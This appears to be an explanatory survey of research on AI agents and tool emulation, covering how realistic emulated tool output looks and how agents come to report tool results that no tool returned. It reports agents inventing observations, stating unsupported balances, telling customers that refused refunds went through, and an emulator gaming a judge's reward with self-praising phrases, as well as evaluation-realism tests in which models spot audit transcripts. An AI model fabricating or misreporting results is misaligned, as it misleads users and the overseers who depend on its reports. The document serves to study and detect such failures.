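# What realistic tool emulation shows about how convincing an AI agent's fabricated tool results can be

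## Tool calls, emulated tools and fabricated observations

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools (ordinary programs such as a web search, a database query or a payment service) and reading what they return. To test an agent without touching real systems, developers sometimes have a second language model stand in for a tool and make up its output. People who judge this output often find it realistic. Agents also sometimes report tool results that no tool returned. This suggests that someone who judges an agent's work by how plausible it looks could miss an invented result.

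### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies arguments. The software around the model, known as the harness, reads the call, runs the program and adds the program's output to the conversation as text, called the observation. The model reads the observation and writes either another call or a final answer, which ends the loop. The transcript is the record of the messages, calls and observations.

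Suppose an agent at a shop's help desk must refund order 4417 for $38.50 and report the customer's new store-credit balance. It has already looked up the account and read a balance of $12.00. It now writes:

```json
{"id": "call_02", "name": "issue_refund", "input": {"order_id": 4417, "amount": 38.50}}
```

The three fields follow the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, where the identifier lets the harness match a result to its call. The payment tool then credits the customer's account and returns one line confirming the refund and the new balance of $50.50.

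Two separate things have happened there. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark for agents that use office software, describe a programming interface as a function that takes a request *r* and a system state *S* and gives back a new state *S′* and an output *O*:

*f*: (*r*, *S*) → (*S′*, *O*)

For the refund, *S′* is the shop's database with $50.50 in the customer's row, and *O* is the confirmation line. The change from *S* to *S′* is the call's side effect. The agent sees only *r* and *O*.

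*O* is only text. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) formally defines an observation, for models with tools, as a string added to the model's context between an opening marker and a closing one. The Claude interface has no separate role for tools, so Anthropic puts tool results inside ordinary user messages. The agent therefore depends entirely on what the harness passes along, and researchers often exploit this. To test how agents cope with errors, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, intercept an agent's first call and return a timeout or some other error message in place of the real result. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, placed a gateway between agents and simulated copies of ten business products, including Salesforce and Zendesk. In a few of their tasks, the gateway doesn't make the change an agent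 requests but returns exactly the response the product would give if the change had succeeded.

### One reply from three sources

An emulator is a language model that produces a tool's output in place of the tool. LangChain, a framework for building agents, offers one as a testing option. The developer lists some tools, and a model answers calls to them without running them. Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation* describes a similar component for when the real tool needs live infrastructure or would have unwanted side effects. This component checks that the generated reply has the right fields, and it can share state across related tools. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) prompts its emulator to produce concrete, specific data that mirrors real tool behavior, to use no placeholders, and to answer a malformed call with an error.

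An agent can write the same kind of text without being asked to. Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in the company's course on agents, shows how easily this happens. The lesson's prompt describes a weather tool and sets out a format in which an "Observation" follows each action. When the user asks about London, the model writes the action and continues without any tool running, inventing an observation (partly cloudy, 12°C) and a final answer that repeats it. To prevent this, the harness uses a stop sequence to halt the model just before it would write the observation, then runs the function and pastes in the real output. The lesson's function is a stub that reports sunny weather and low temperatures for any city, so its output is no better a guide to London's weather than the invented observation, and a reader could not have judged from the text which was more reliable.

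Back at the help desk, here is the reply to the refund call from three different writers:

```
payment tool:          {"order_id": 4417, "status": "refunded", "amount": 38.50, "new_balance": 50.50}
emulator:              {"order_id": 4417, "status": "refunded", "amount": 38.50, "new_balance": 50.50}
agent, no call made:   {"order_id": 4417, "status": "refunded", "amount": 38.50, "new_balance": 50.50}
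```

The results match largely because a model that has read the task and the earlier lookup can work out every value in the line. The order number and the amount come from the task, and the new balance is $12.00 plus $38.50. A real payment service would probably add a refund identifier, which neither the emulator nor the agent could know. Each would have to make one up, and it would look fine until somebody searched for it in the payment system. The three also leave different balances in the shop's database, where the customer has $50.50 after the real call but still has $12.00 after the other two.

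### Five cases that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "fabrication" and "hallucination" for several different events. The table applies five of them to the refund.

| Case | What happens with order 4417 | Did the refund tool run? |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated output | A tester switches on an emulator, which returns the confirmation. The tester knows its origin. | No, by design |
| Invented observation | The agent writes the confirmation itself, in the place where a tool's output belongs. | No |
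| Unsupported answer | The agent tells the customer that the balance is now $50.50, and no tool returned that figure. | No, or it ran and returned nothing usable |
| Misreported observation | The tool refuses the refund, and the agent reports it as paid. | Yes |
| Altered log | Someone edits the stored transcript after the run, so that a refusal reads as a success. | Either |

An agent connected to an emulator may have no way to tell that its tool results are emulated, but the person who runs the test and draws conclusions from it knows. This safeguard is missing when an agent invents an observation or gives an unsupported answer, because the agent then presents a result that no tool returned as if it were real.

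The London weather report is an invented observation. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier Claude models frequently did something similar. When a task needed a shell or a database they did not have, they wrote out both the call and its result as if something had run. Such invented results can mislead auditors. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of errors in industrial multi-agent systems, defines a "referential" hallucination as a mention of an entity, observation or earlier result that is absent from the preceding steps. That definition covers a balance that appears only in the final answer. But if the agent first invented an observation containing the balance, an auditor who searches the earlier steps will find apparent support for it.

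Most of the cases that researchers have measured as fabrication are unsupported answers. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted answers that asserted a tool's result when no tool had run. Where full logs survive, nearly all the runs without a call happened because the model wrote an action and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer and dropped the action. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) covers cases where the agent makes a proper call, the tool returns nothing usable, and the agent states a value anyway. Its judge separates these fabrications from honest reports of failure, hedged answers and refusals that misstate the reason. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, also score the final answer, and found a confident wrong one in 6–26% of runs with faulty tools. Their category is broader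 because it includes agents that relied on corrupted data from a tool.

An unsupported claim can also have real consequences before the run ends. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) traces a flight booking in which the agent clicked a button, skipped the page snapshot that would have shown the outcome, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status, although nobody had verified the booking.

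Announcing a tool call without making it is not fabrication. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a customer-service test, a tool runs only when the agent writes a bracketed marker. A model called Muse Glimmer 30B kept telling a customer that it was looking up the account and never wrote the marker. It stated no result, but if it had quoted a balance, that answer would have been unsupported.

Agents also commonly misreport real observations, and these cases need separate treatment because the transcript contains the evidence against them. In most of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, the gateway refused every change and returned an error stating that nothing had changed. False claims about actions or records were still the most frequent violation, occurring in 290 of 2,304 answered runs. Typically, the agent told a customer or colleague that the refused change had gone through. In a subtler case, a refund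 conversation in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the tool twice returned that the order was not eligible. GPT-5.5 admitted that no refund had gone through, but told the customer that one "should" follow once someone corrected the eligibility flag, a claim that nothing in the tool's replies supported. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) uses the term "perception hallucination" for cases where the agent makes the right call and then misreads, omits or distorts what comes back.

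Unsupported answers are not always easy to distinguish from misread tool replies. Pysklo and colleagues show Claude Haiku 4.5 trying to organize files through the wrong part of an interface, getting back empty replies, and declaring the task complete. One can describe this as misreading a real reply or as asserting a result that no reply supported.

Altering a log requires write access to the stored record, which an agent does not gain merely by writing text. An altered log is a false record, whereas in the other cases the transcript can accurately record what the model wrote and what the harness returned.

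### The argument from emulators to fabrications

The reasoning that connects emulators to unnoticed fabrications has three premises.

1. Judges who look at emulated tool output find it realistic most of the time.
2. An agent that fabricates a tool result draws on the same ability as an emulator, and its fabrication is about as realistic.
3. People and models who review agents' work casually apply no stricter test than those judges did.

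Therefore, fabricated tool results can pass casual review.

Casual review means reading a transcript or an answer for plausibility without consulting anything outside it. The conclusion is modest as worded, since the London example already makes it hard to deny that some fabrications could pass such a review. The premises add a reason to expect this to happen often.

The first premise is about realism, or how much an output looks to a judge like something the tool would return. Fidelity is a harder standard because it measures how closely the output matches what the real tool returns for the same call in the same state. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to emulate tools, graders compare each simulated reply with the real one, though the paper notes that the emulator has no access to the real environment's state. An emulator that answered the refund call with a balance of $47.25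 could score well on realism but would be wrong. Realism matters most for a casual reviewer, who has no real reply to compare with the output.

The second premise matters most and has the least support so far. In its favor, many emulators are ordinary general-purpose models with a prompt. LangChain's default has been Claude Sonnet 4.5, which developers also use to run agents. But emulators, unlike agents, have instructions to be realistic. Training differs as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, tells developers who train a model on recorded agent runs to leave the tool results out of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Otherwise, it warns, they teach the model "to hallucinate the environment". An agent trained this way has had less direct training in writing tool output than a purpose-built emulator. Emulators also produce raw tool output, which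 is directly relevant to invented observations, whereas most measured fabrications are claims in a final answer. A claim such as "Your new balance is $50.50" may well be easier to pass off than a full JSON reply, because it has no field names or formatting to get wrong.

The third premise could fail in either direction. A reviewer with money at stake may be more suspicious than a judge rating samples, while one with two hundred transcripts to get through may be much less so. But neither can distinguish two runs by reading text that is identical in both. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrates this in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated support desk with a refund tool very like the one above. He planted faults, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, in otherwise correct runs. In all 151 pairs where the fault left the final reply unchanged, a model that saw only the customer's request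 and the reply gave the faulty run and its clean original the same verdict. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. These were procedural faults in runs with genuine observations, so the result does not show that reading every step would expose an observation the agent had invented.

A further claim is that checks that do not rely on appearance still work. In the notation of Pysklo and colleagues, a fabrication supplies an *O* but leaves *S* unchanged. Their benchmark compares copies of the system's tables from before and after each run. For order 4417, that comparison would show the customer's balance still at $12.00, however convincing the JSON looked. The harness's log would contain no refund call, and there would be no signed receipt for one. The claim is weaker for calls that only read data. A real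 balance lookup does not change the database, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether one took place. The reviewer has to repeat the lookup or find out from the harness whether it ran.

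## How closely emulated tool output resembles real output

The first premise is that judges find emulated tool output realistic most of the time. Whether this is true depends on what the judges can compare the output with. Some have only the output and a general idea of how such tools behave, some also have the tool's documentation, and a few have the real tool's reply to the same call. Emulators tend to do worse when judges have more to compare with, and some do very badly on calls that the real tool would have refused.

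### Four standards of resemblance

Suppose the customer in the refund example spends $5.00 of store credit just after the agent looks up the $12.00 balance. The refund of $38.50 then brings the true balance to $45.50. An emulator knows nothing of the purchase and works from the earlier lookup:

```
payment tool:  {"order_id": 4417, "status": "refunded", "amount": 38.50, "new_balance": 45.50}
emulator:      {"order_id": 4417, "status": "refunded", "amount": 38.50, "new_balance": 50.50}
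```

The emulator's line meets three standards that researchers use and fails a fourth.

| Standard | What the judge compares the output with | Does the emulator's line pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible to a reader | A general idea of what such tools return | Yes. It looks like a refund confirmation. |
| Faithful to the documentation | The tool's documentation and the call | Yes. It has the documented fields and the requested amount. |
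| Indistinguishable from real output | A genuine reply shown beside it, without labels | Yes. Nothing in the two lines shows which one is genuine. |
| Equal to the real response | The genuine reply to the same call in the same state | No. The balance is $5.00 too high. |

A reader who remembers the $12.00 lookup may mistake the emulator's line for the real one, because $12.00 plus $38.50 is $50.50, which makes the real tool's figure look like an error. Real output reflects events that the transcript never mentions, so it can look stranger than fabricated output.

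Emulated output is realistic if it is plausible or indistinguishable from real output, but it is strictly faithful only if it equals the real output. Output that matches the tool's documentation falls between realism and strict fidelity, because documentation describes the kinds of reply a tool can give but not the exact reply it would give at a given time. The first premise requires only plausibility, but the stricter standards show how much a better-equipped reader could catch.

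### Human judges and single replies

Emulators are useful partly because live tools are unreliable for testing. ToolBench, an early benchmark for tool-using models, sends calls to thousands of online services. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) scanned those services for *StableToolBench* and found that only 44.4% of calls still succeeded. They built a server that first checks for a stored reply to the same call, then tries the live service, and as a last resort uses GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model of that time, to write a reply. The emulator's prompt contains the service's documentation and up to five real calls with their replies. An earlier emulator, ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2023), simulates tools for safety scenarios.

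To test how real the emulated replies looked, the team took 70 services that still worked and paired a real reply from each with an emulated one. Three annotators read the call, a description of the service and both replies. They judged which reply seemed more like a real response overall, which followed the documented format more accurately, and which better fulfilled the request. They often called a tie, but when they chose one, they tended to prefer the emulated reply.

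This is direct evidence of how hard emulated output is to distinguish from real output, because the annotators had genuine output in front of them and could not reliably pick it out. However, it comes from a small test of one emulator from 2024. Two of the three questions concern how well a reply fits the documentation and the request, which genuine services often do badly, and the emulator was prompted to write 100 to 200 words of "rich information" with practical content. The annotators' lean may therefore show that people expect real tools to be more helpful than they are. If so, a casual reviewer has the same expectation and is more likely to believe a helpful fabrication.

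Guo and colleagues argue that an emulator asked about today's weather need only produce a reasonable temperature, not the actual one. Their second test therefore measures how faithful the outputs are to the documentation. One evaluator read 50 of the emulated outputs alongside the documentation and judged 45 (90%) reasonable, three unreasonable and two uncertain.

Fifty outputs leave a good deal of room for chance. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, is

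(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.90, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives 0.871 ± 0.085, or about 79% to 96%. The range accounts only for chance in which outputs the team sampled, not for how lenient the single evaluator was. The evaluator also saw no genuine outputs in this test, so it is unknown what share of those would have passed.

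A reviewer who looked for repeated replies would have detected very little of the emulation. When the team made five different calls to each of 60 emulated services, only two services gave the same reply twice.

Later studies have mostly replaced human annotators with model judges, which can check far more output. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), a model judge checked 26,716 emulated replies against the tool's specification, the call's arguments and the earlier replies in the same run. It rated 96.0% of them valid, and 88.7% passed a stricter count that also required consistency with the history. These figures agree with the 2024 result and come from a much larger sample, but the sample includes only successful runs, and the judge again had no real replies for comparison. The figures support the claim that emulated output is plausible and fits its documentation, but they don't show that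 it is correct.

### Scoring replies against the real ones

The same research group later directly measured how far emulated output differs from real output. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected real requests and replies from about 7,500 online services and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reproduce the replies. They tested the resulting model, MirrorAPI, on 200 successful and 100 failed calls to services absent from its training data, and ran several general-purpose models on the same calls.

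The results include three measures, each of something different. The first is a score out of 10 from GPT-4o, which sees the real reply but is instructed not to score similarity to it and to give full marks to any reply that is reasonable for the service. The score therefore measures faithfulness to the documentation and the request.

The second measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the word sequences in one text also occur in another. For sequences of one to four words, with *p*₁ to *p*₄ as the shares that match, the formula is

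BLEU-4 = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *B* is a penalty for replies shorter than the real one. In the refund example, each line splits at the spaces into eight pieces, and only the last piece differs. The matching shares are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, which multiply to 1/2. There is no length penalty, so the score is the fourth root of 1/2, about 0.84, or 84 on a scale of 100. An emulator can thus get the only figure that matters to the customer wrong and still score 84. A reply with the right balance in a different layout could score far lower.

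The third measure is cosine similarity. An embedding model turns each reply into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Replies about the same thing score high even when their wording differs. The two refund lines would probably score close to 100, so this measure penalizes a wrong balance even less than BLEU does.

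| Emulator | Judge's score: successful / failing calls | BLEU: successful / failing | Cosine: successful / failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.93 / 2.06 | 13.4 / 10.7 | 63.1 / 36.0 |
| o1-preview | 7.67 / 1.81 | 19.2 / 8.4 | 65.6 / 37.2 |
| MirrorAPI | 6.86 / 8.28 | 35.6 / 89.9 | 69.9 / 94.1 |

On successful calls, the models' ranking depends on the measure used. The judge preferred o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, to MirrorAPI, but MirrorAPI's replies shared much more of their wording with the real ones. A model that reasons well about documentation can write a reply that looks better but is less like the real one than a reply from a model that has learned how services actually answer.

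Even MirrorAPI did not come close to matching real output on successful calls to unfamiliar services. Its cosine score was less than seven points above GPT-4o's, and its BLEU score was 35.6. For services in its training data, its BLEU score was between 74 and 86. Training can teach an emulator how a service typically behaves, but the content of a successful reply usually depends on data the emulator doesn't have.

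These results may still overstate how closely emulators that work from documentation match real tools. The documentation was often so poor that Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o remove pairs in which the real reply did not match it. Real output therefore regularly differs from what the documentation describes, and the removed replies are the ones that would have been hardest for an emulator to predict.

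To test whether the differences matter to an agent, the team also ran three models on 158 tasks, with tools that were real, emulated by GPT-4o or emulated by MirrorAPI. Agents solved about as many tasks with MirrorAPI as with the real tools, but significantly fewer with GPT-4o's emulation. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judge read records of agents' work and decided whether each task had succeeded. It recognized 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools, and 87.5% of the failures with either. The simulated replies evidently kept most of the information the judge needed, so an emulator can be useful even if it doesn't fully match the real tool.

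### Why some emulators invent success

In the table, GPT-4o's score falls from 5.93 to 2.06 on failing calls, and o1-preview's falls from 7.67 to 1.81. When the real service returned an error, these emulators tended to write the reply a successful call would have produced. That also explains the low cosine scores, because an error message and a page of results are about different things.

Part of the cause is that the prompts asked for it. The 2024 emulator's prompt says that the error field "should remain empty". It also tells the model to ignore examples that are null or ineffective, and to use its own judgment if most of the examples are error messages. The instruction suits a benchmark that needs working tools, but it rules out an honest refusal. The main prompt published with MirrorAPI repeats the instruction and asks for a reply that reflects the service's intended function "even if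 the input parameters are incorrect". If GPT-4o and o1-preview worked from this prompt, as seems likely, their low scores are partly a result of following instructions.

The prompt's request for an empty error field only partly explains GPT-4o's low score on failing calls. A second published prompt, which has the model reason about the service first, allows an error when something is wrong with the input. With that prompt, GPT-4o scored 3.72 on failing calls, up from 2.06 but still poor. MirrorAPI scored 8.28 even with the prompt that asks for an empty error field, evidently because its training data included around 10,000 failed calls.

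The failures in this dataset came from problems with the parameters, such as a missing required value, and a careful reader of the documentation could have spotted many of them. Other failures can't be predicted from the documentation. The payment service might have an undocumented rule against refunding orders older than sixty days, or somebody might have refunded order 4417 yesterday. The emulator has neither the rule nor the current state of the database, so a reply of "refunded" would be plausible and faithful to the documentation, but false.

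An emulator that lacks information does not always lean towards reporting success. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) simulated workplace and social media apps that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They checked their simulators against 50 real calls to Lark, a collaboration app, 25 successful and 25 failed. Before each call, they restored the app's data to its earlier state so that a missing user or calendar would not cause errors. They compared a baseline that relied on documentation alone with a program that a language model had written after studying many real calls, including deliberately faulty ones.

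| Simulator | 25 calls that really succeeded | 25 calls that really failed |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 12 accepted, 13 refused | 8 accepted, 17 refused |
| Program built from real calls | 23 accepted, 2 refused | 1 accepted, 24 refused |

The documentation-only baseline matched the real outcome in 29 of 50 cases, or 58%. The Wilson interval runs from about 44% to 71%, which includes the 50% expected from tossing a coin, so the baseline may have been no better than chance. It also made more false refusals than false successes, so the bias towards success depends on the prompt and model. Wang and colleagues attribute the false refusals to the simulator applying constraints that don't exist. They still regard a false success as more harmful, because the simulator silently accepts an invalid request.

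The program built from real calls matched the outcome in 47 of 50 cases, or 94%. Its wording was also much closer to Lark's. Wang and colleagues used four measures of text similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- BLEU, as above, which rose from 0.23 for the baseline to 0.74 for the program.
- ROUGE, which measures how much of the real reply's wording the simulator recovered, and rose from 0.23 to 0.74.
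- TF-IDF, which gives extra weight to rare pieces of text such as error codes, and rose from 0.21 to 0.74.
- METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and checks that matching words come in the same order, and rose from 0.32 to 0.87.

The baseline wrote generic error messages where Lark returns specific codes in a nested structure. Someone who works with Lark every day might notice this, but most reviewers would have no reason to find a generic error message suspicious.

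### What changes when the emulator can see the code and the data

If missing information causes many of these errors, an emulator that has the information should do better. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested this with 400 calls from 167 simulated environments. They showed seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tool's program code and the full state of its data before the call. Each model had to write the tool's reply and list every change the call would make to the data. The team then ran the code and scored both parts by exact match, without a judge.

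Under these conditions the bias towards success largely disappeared. On 20 failing calls, six of the seven models reproduced the error text exactly in 80–95% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15%, because it returned the error message without the structure around it. For every failing call, all seven models correctly predicted that the data would not change. Twenty calls is a small sample, but the contrast with GPT-4o's 2.06 out of 10 is large. On successful calls that only read data, the models reproduced the text exactly in 62.5–85% of cases, depending on the model and the type of call. Emulators can therefore often meet even the equality standard for text if they can read the code and data that determine the reply.

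Predicting the effects of a call was much harder. On the 300 calls that changed data, GPT-5.4 predicted the reply exactly 75.7% of the time but the new state only 22.7% of the time. No model exceeded 23.0% on the new state. Some errors were unavoidable, since a model cannot predict the exact timestamp generated when the code runs. In other cases, the models missed secondary changes. In the refund example, an emulator might write the correct confirmation but omit the row that the payment tool also adds to a transaction log.

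These models often got the reply (*O*) right and the resulting state (*S′*) wrong. Liu and colleagues looked at wrong state predictions for calls that made three or more changes. For four of the models, between 50% and 64% of those errors came with a fully correct reply, so someone reading the reply would see no sign of the mistake. The models ran without their extended reasoning mode in these tests, so the numbers probably understate their best performance.

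### Good form and weak facts

The broadest comparison with real output is *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which covers seven kinds of environment, from tool calls and web search to command lines and phone screens. Its benchmark has 2,170 samples from agents' runs on established tasks, each with the real observation. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares the emulated observation with the real one and scores it on five dimensions:

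- Format: whether the output follows the structural conventions of the environment.
- Factuality: whether the facts it states, such as file contents or returned values, are correct.
- Consistency: whether it agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- Realism: whether its style, patterns and values resemble those of the real environment.
- Quality: whether it is complete without being padded.

The final score is the average, scaled from 0 to 100, and not the percentage of correct replies. The judge requires an exact match only for content that follows necessarily from the call, such as the result of a calculation. A software version that the emulator could not have known need only be plausible, and a timestamp need only have the right format and range. Presumably, the balance after the refund would have to match exactly, while a refund identifier would only have to look right.

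The largest Qwen-AgentWorld model, trained specifically as an emulator, scored 58.71 overall, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 58.25. On tool calls alone, GPT-5.4 (70.10) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (70.00), also a general-purpose model, did slightly better than the Qwen-AgentWorld model (68.24). Its base model had scored 68.31 on tool calls before the emulator training, so the training brought no measurable improvement there. Search was the hardest category for every model, with a best score of 37.82. To emulate a search engine, a model has to supply facts about a changing web, which it can't get from knowing what search results generally look like.

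All three judge models tested ranked format and consistency as the emulators' strongest dimensions and factuality as the weakest. A reader can assess format and consistency from the transcript alone, but checking factuality usually requires looking something up, so a casual reviewer could miss the emulators' main weakness.

Judges can also make the problem worse when their scores serve as the training reward. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the output more accurate. The team then based part of the reward on programs that check the answer, and gave no credit for self-praise where the output had to match exactly. The judge was a model rather than a person, but the result shows how a reward for looking right can favor claims of success.

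The team also tried rewarding realism more directly by having a judge decide whether an output could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training on this reward barely made progress. One reason was that some emulated outputs were identical or nearly identical to the real ones, so the judge's verdicts on them were arbitrary.

### Telling whole transcripts apart

All of these tests score one reply at a time, although some judges also see what came before. Strong models, at least, recognize longer stretches of emulated output more easily. The best evidence comes from safety audits, in which one model plays the user and invents the tool results while another, the target, works on a task. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed target models pairs of complete transcripts, one from an audit and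 one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit over the genuine transcript in 10% of pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%. The researchers then let the emulating model draft several versions of each move and revise them using criticism from a copy of the target. The rates rose to 26%, 23%, 7% and 6% respectively, so all four models still identified the genuine transcript most of the time.

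How realistic emulated output seems depends heavily on the judge. In a separate set of audits, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, chose the unrefined audit as more realistic in 66% of pairs, while Sonnet 4.6 did so in 12% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3%. Haiku made the same kind of error as the three annotators in 2024, who also leaned towards the emulated output.

The scenarios were also a clue, because the audits often involve dramatic situations that are rare in ordinary use, such as an opportunity for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore ran another test in which each audit started from the first message of a real coding session, and a model compared it with the original session. With either of their two techniques on its own, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still preferred the emulated version less than 20% of the time. The unusual tasks explain some of the difference,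 but the emulated environment is also distinguishable from a real one. The auditing model writes the user's later messages as well as the tool results, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from the tools.

These results limit the first premise but do not overturn it. A strong model can usually recognize a long emulated transcript when it has a real one beside it and knows that one of the two is emulated. A casual reviewer has neither advantage and may also have much less evidence, since an agent that invents one observation in an otherwise real run leaves only one false reply to find.

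## How agents come to report results that no tool returned

An agent usually invents tool output because something went wrong while it was working on an answer, whereas an emulator does so because a developer told it to. The agent may answer before its call has run, mistake a useless reply for a good one, calculate from incomplete data, or write its own version of a document it could not get. Researchers have measured these cases separately and found rates from zero to 70%. Much of that variation comes from the harness, the tools' error messages and the wording of the task, so no single figure describes how often agents fabricate.

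### An answer before the call has run

Gurram ran 13 models with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. In the harness, a model starts a line with "Action:" to call a tool and a line with "Final Answer:" to finish. For the refund, a model might write both lines in one go:

```
Action: issue_refund {"order_id": 4417, "amount": 38.50}
Final Answer: I have refunded $38.50, and your new balance is $50.50.
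```

The second line is a guess, because the refund has not happened yet. It becomes the agent's report in four steps:

1. The model writes the action. The harness has no stop sequence, so nothing makes the model pause there.
2. The model keeps writing and adds the answer it would expect to give after a successful refund.
3. The harness looks for a final answer before it looks for an action, and finds one.
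4. The run ends. The refund tool never receives the call, and the customer reads that the balance is $50.50 when it is still $12.00.

This happened in 462 of the 469 runs that the nine proprietary models finished without an executed call.

Gurram counted fabrications with a rule that excludes runs where the agent refused, left a placeholder or only announced a call. By that rule, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never fabricated, and GPT-4.1-nano did so in 0.5% of runs. Eight models fabricated in 6.5% to 18% of runs. The highest rates were 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. These rates are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the fabrications that a model judge found. By the judge's count, Gemini 2.0 Flash fabricated in 65.5% of runs.

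The rates come from an experiment that also corrupted one argument of each agent's first call. The corruption cannot explain the fabrications, because the agents in those runs executed no call that could be corrupted. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved much the same without any interference. A separate rule-based validator classified 51.0% of its checkable runs as fabricated.

The harness and the model both affect these numbers. All 13 models used the same harness, yet GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 10 of 200. Models also differed in what they wrote when no call ran. The judge counted 29 of GPT-4o-mini's 120 runs without a call as fabrications, and 28 of GPT-4.1-mini's 30. Changing the interface can also change a model's behavior. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model issues calls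 in a dedicated format instead of ordinary text. A different harness therefore removes most of the problem, which a developer who saw only the 61% figure would blame on the model.

A fairly simple remedy is for the harness to reject any final answer that follows an unexecuted action, or to stop the model as soon as it has written the action. The stop sequence in Hugging Face's London weather lesson would not be enough, because a model that skips straight to the final answer never reaches the observation that triggers the stop.

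Gurram also checked whether simulated tools had distorted the results. Four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### A failed tool that reports success

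A better harness guarantees that the call runs, but the tool may still return nothing useful. Sethi and colleagues built the benchmark in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* to test what agents do when this happens. It has 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, eight for each combination of 16 subject areas and eight kinds of failure. A question might ask for the balance of a particular account. Only the tool could supply the answer. The harness forces the agent to call it, and every retry returns the same unusable reply.

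Two of the failures, a server error and a timeout, carry the status "error". The other six carry the status "ok", as if the call had worked. A failed lookup of the customer's store credit could take either form:

```
signalled:    {"status": "error", "message": "server error 500"}
unsignalled:  {"status": "ok", "data": {"balance": "[REDACTED]"}}
```

The main measure is the share of dishonest answers:

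dishonest rate = (*F* + *U*) / *N*

Here *F* is the number of answers that state a value without a warning, *U* is the number of refusals that give a false reason, and *N* is the number of questions. A refusal counts toward *U* if, for example, the agent claims it has no access to account balances when its tool exists to look them up. The team set aside 336 questions about matters outside the tool's described purpose, since an agent could truthfully refuse them on those grounds. On the other 688, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 97 dishonest answers (14.10%), all but one of which stated a value.

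| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | ok | 18.6% |
| Reply without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

Each row covers 86 questions, so the zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. When a tool failed without signalling it, the agent was most likely to go wrong if something stood in place of the answer, even just a redaction mark. It was much less likely to go wrong when the value was visibly missing.

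The 45.3% includes answers that repeat the unusable text, such as a statement that the balance is "#Zx!!", so it is not the rate at which the agent invented believable figures. Even a hurried reader would notice "#Zx!!" but could miss an invented balance of $4,182.30. In 5,111 responses, the judge found only one that stated a value and cautioned that it might be unreliable, so readers can't rely on the agent's tone to spot a fabrication.

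The prompt had a moderate effect. The 14.10% rate came from a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.17%. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, it was 24.67%. CrewAI's prompt contains the strongest demand for a final answer of the framework prompts the team tested. The team read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none tells the model what to do when a tool fails.

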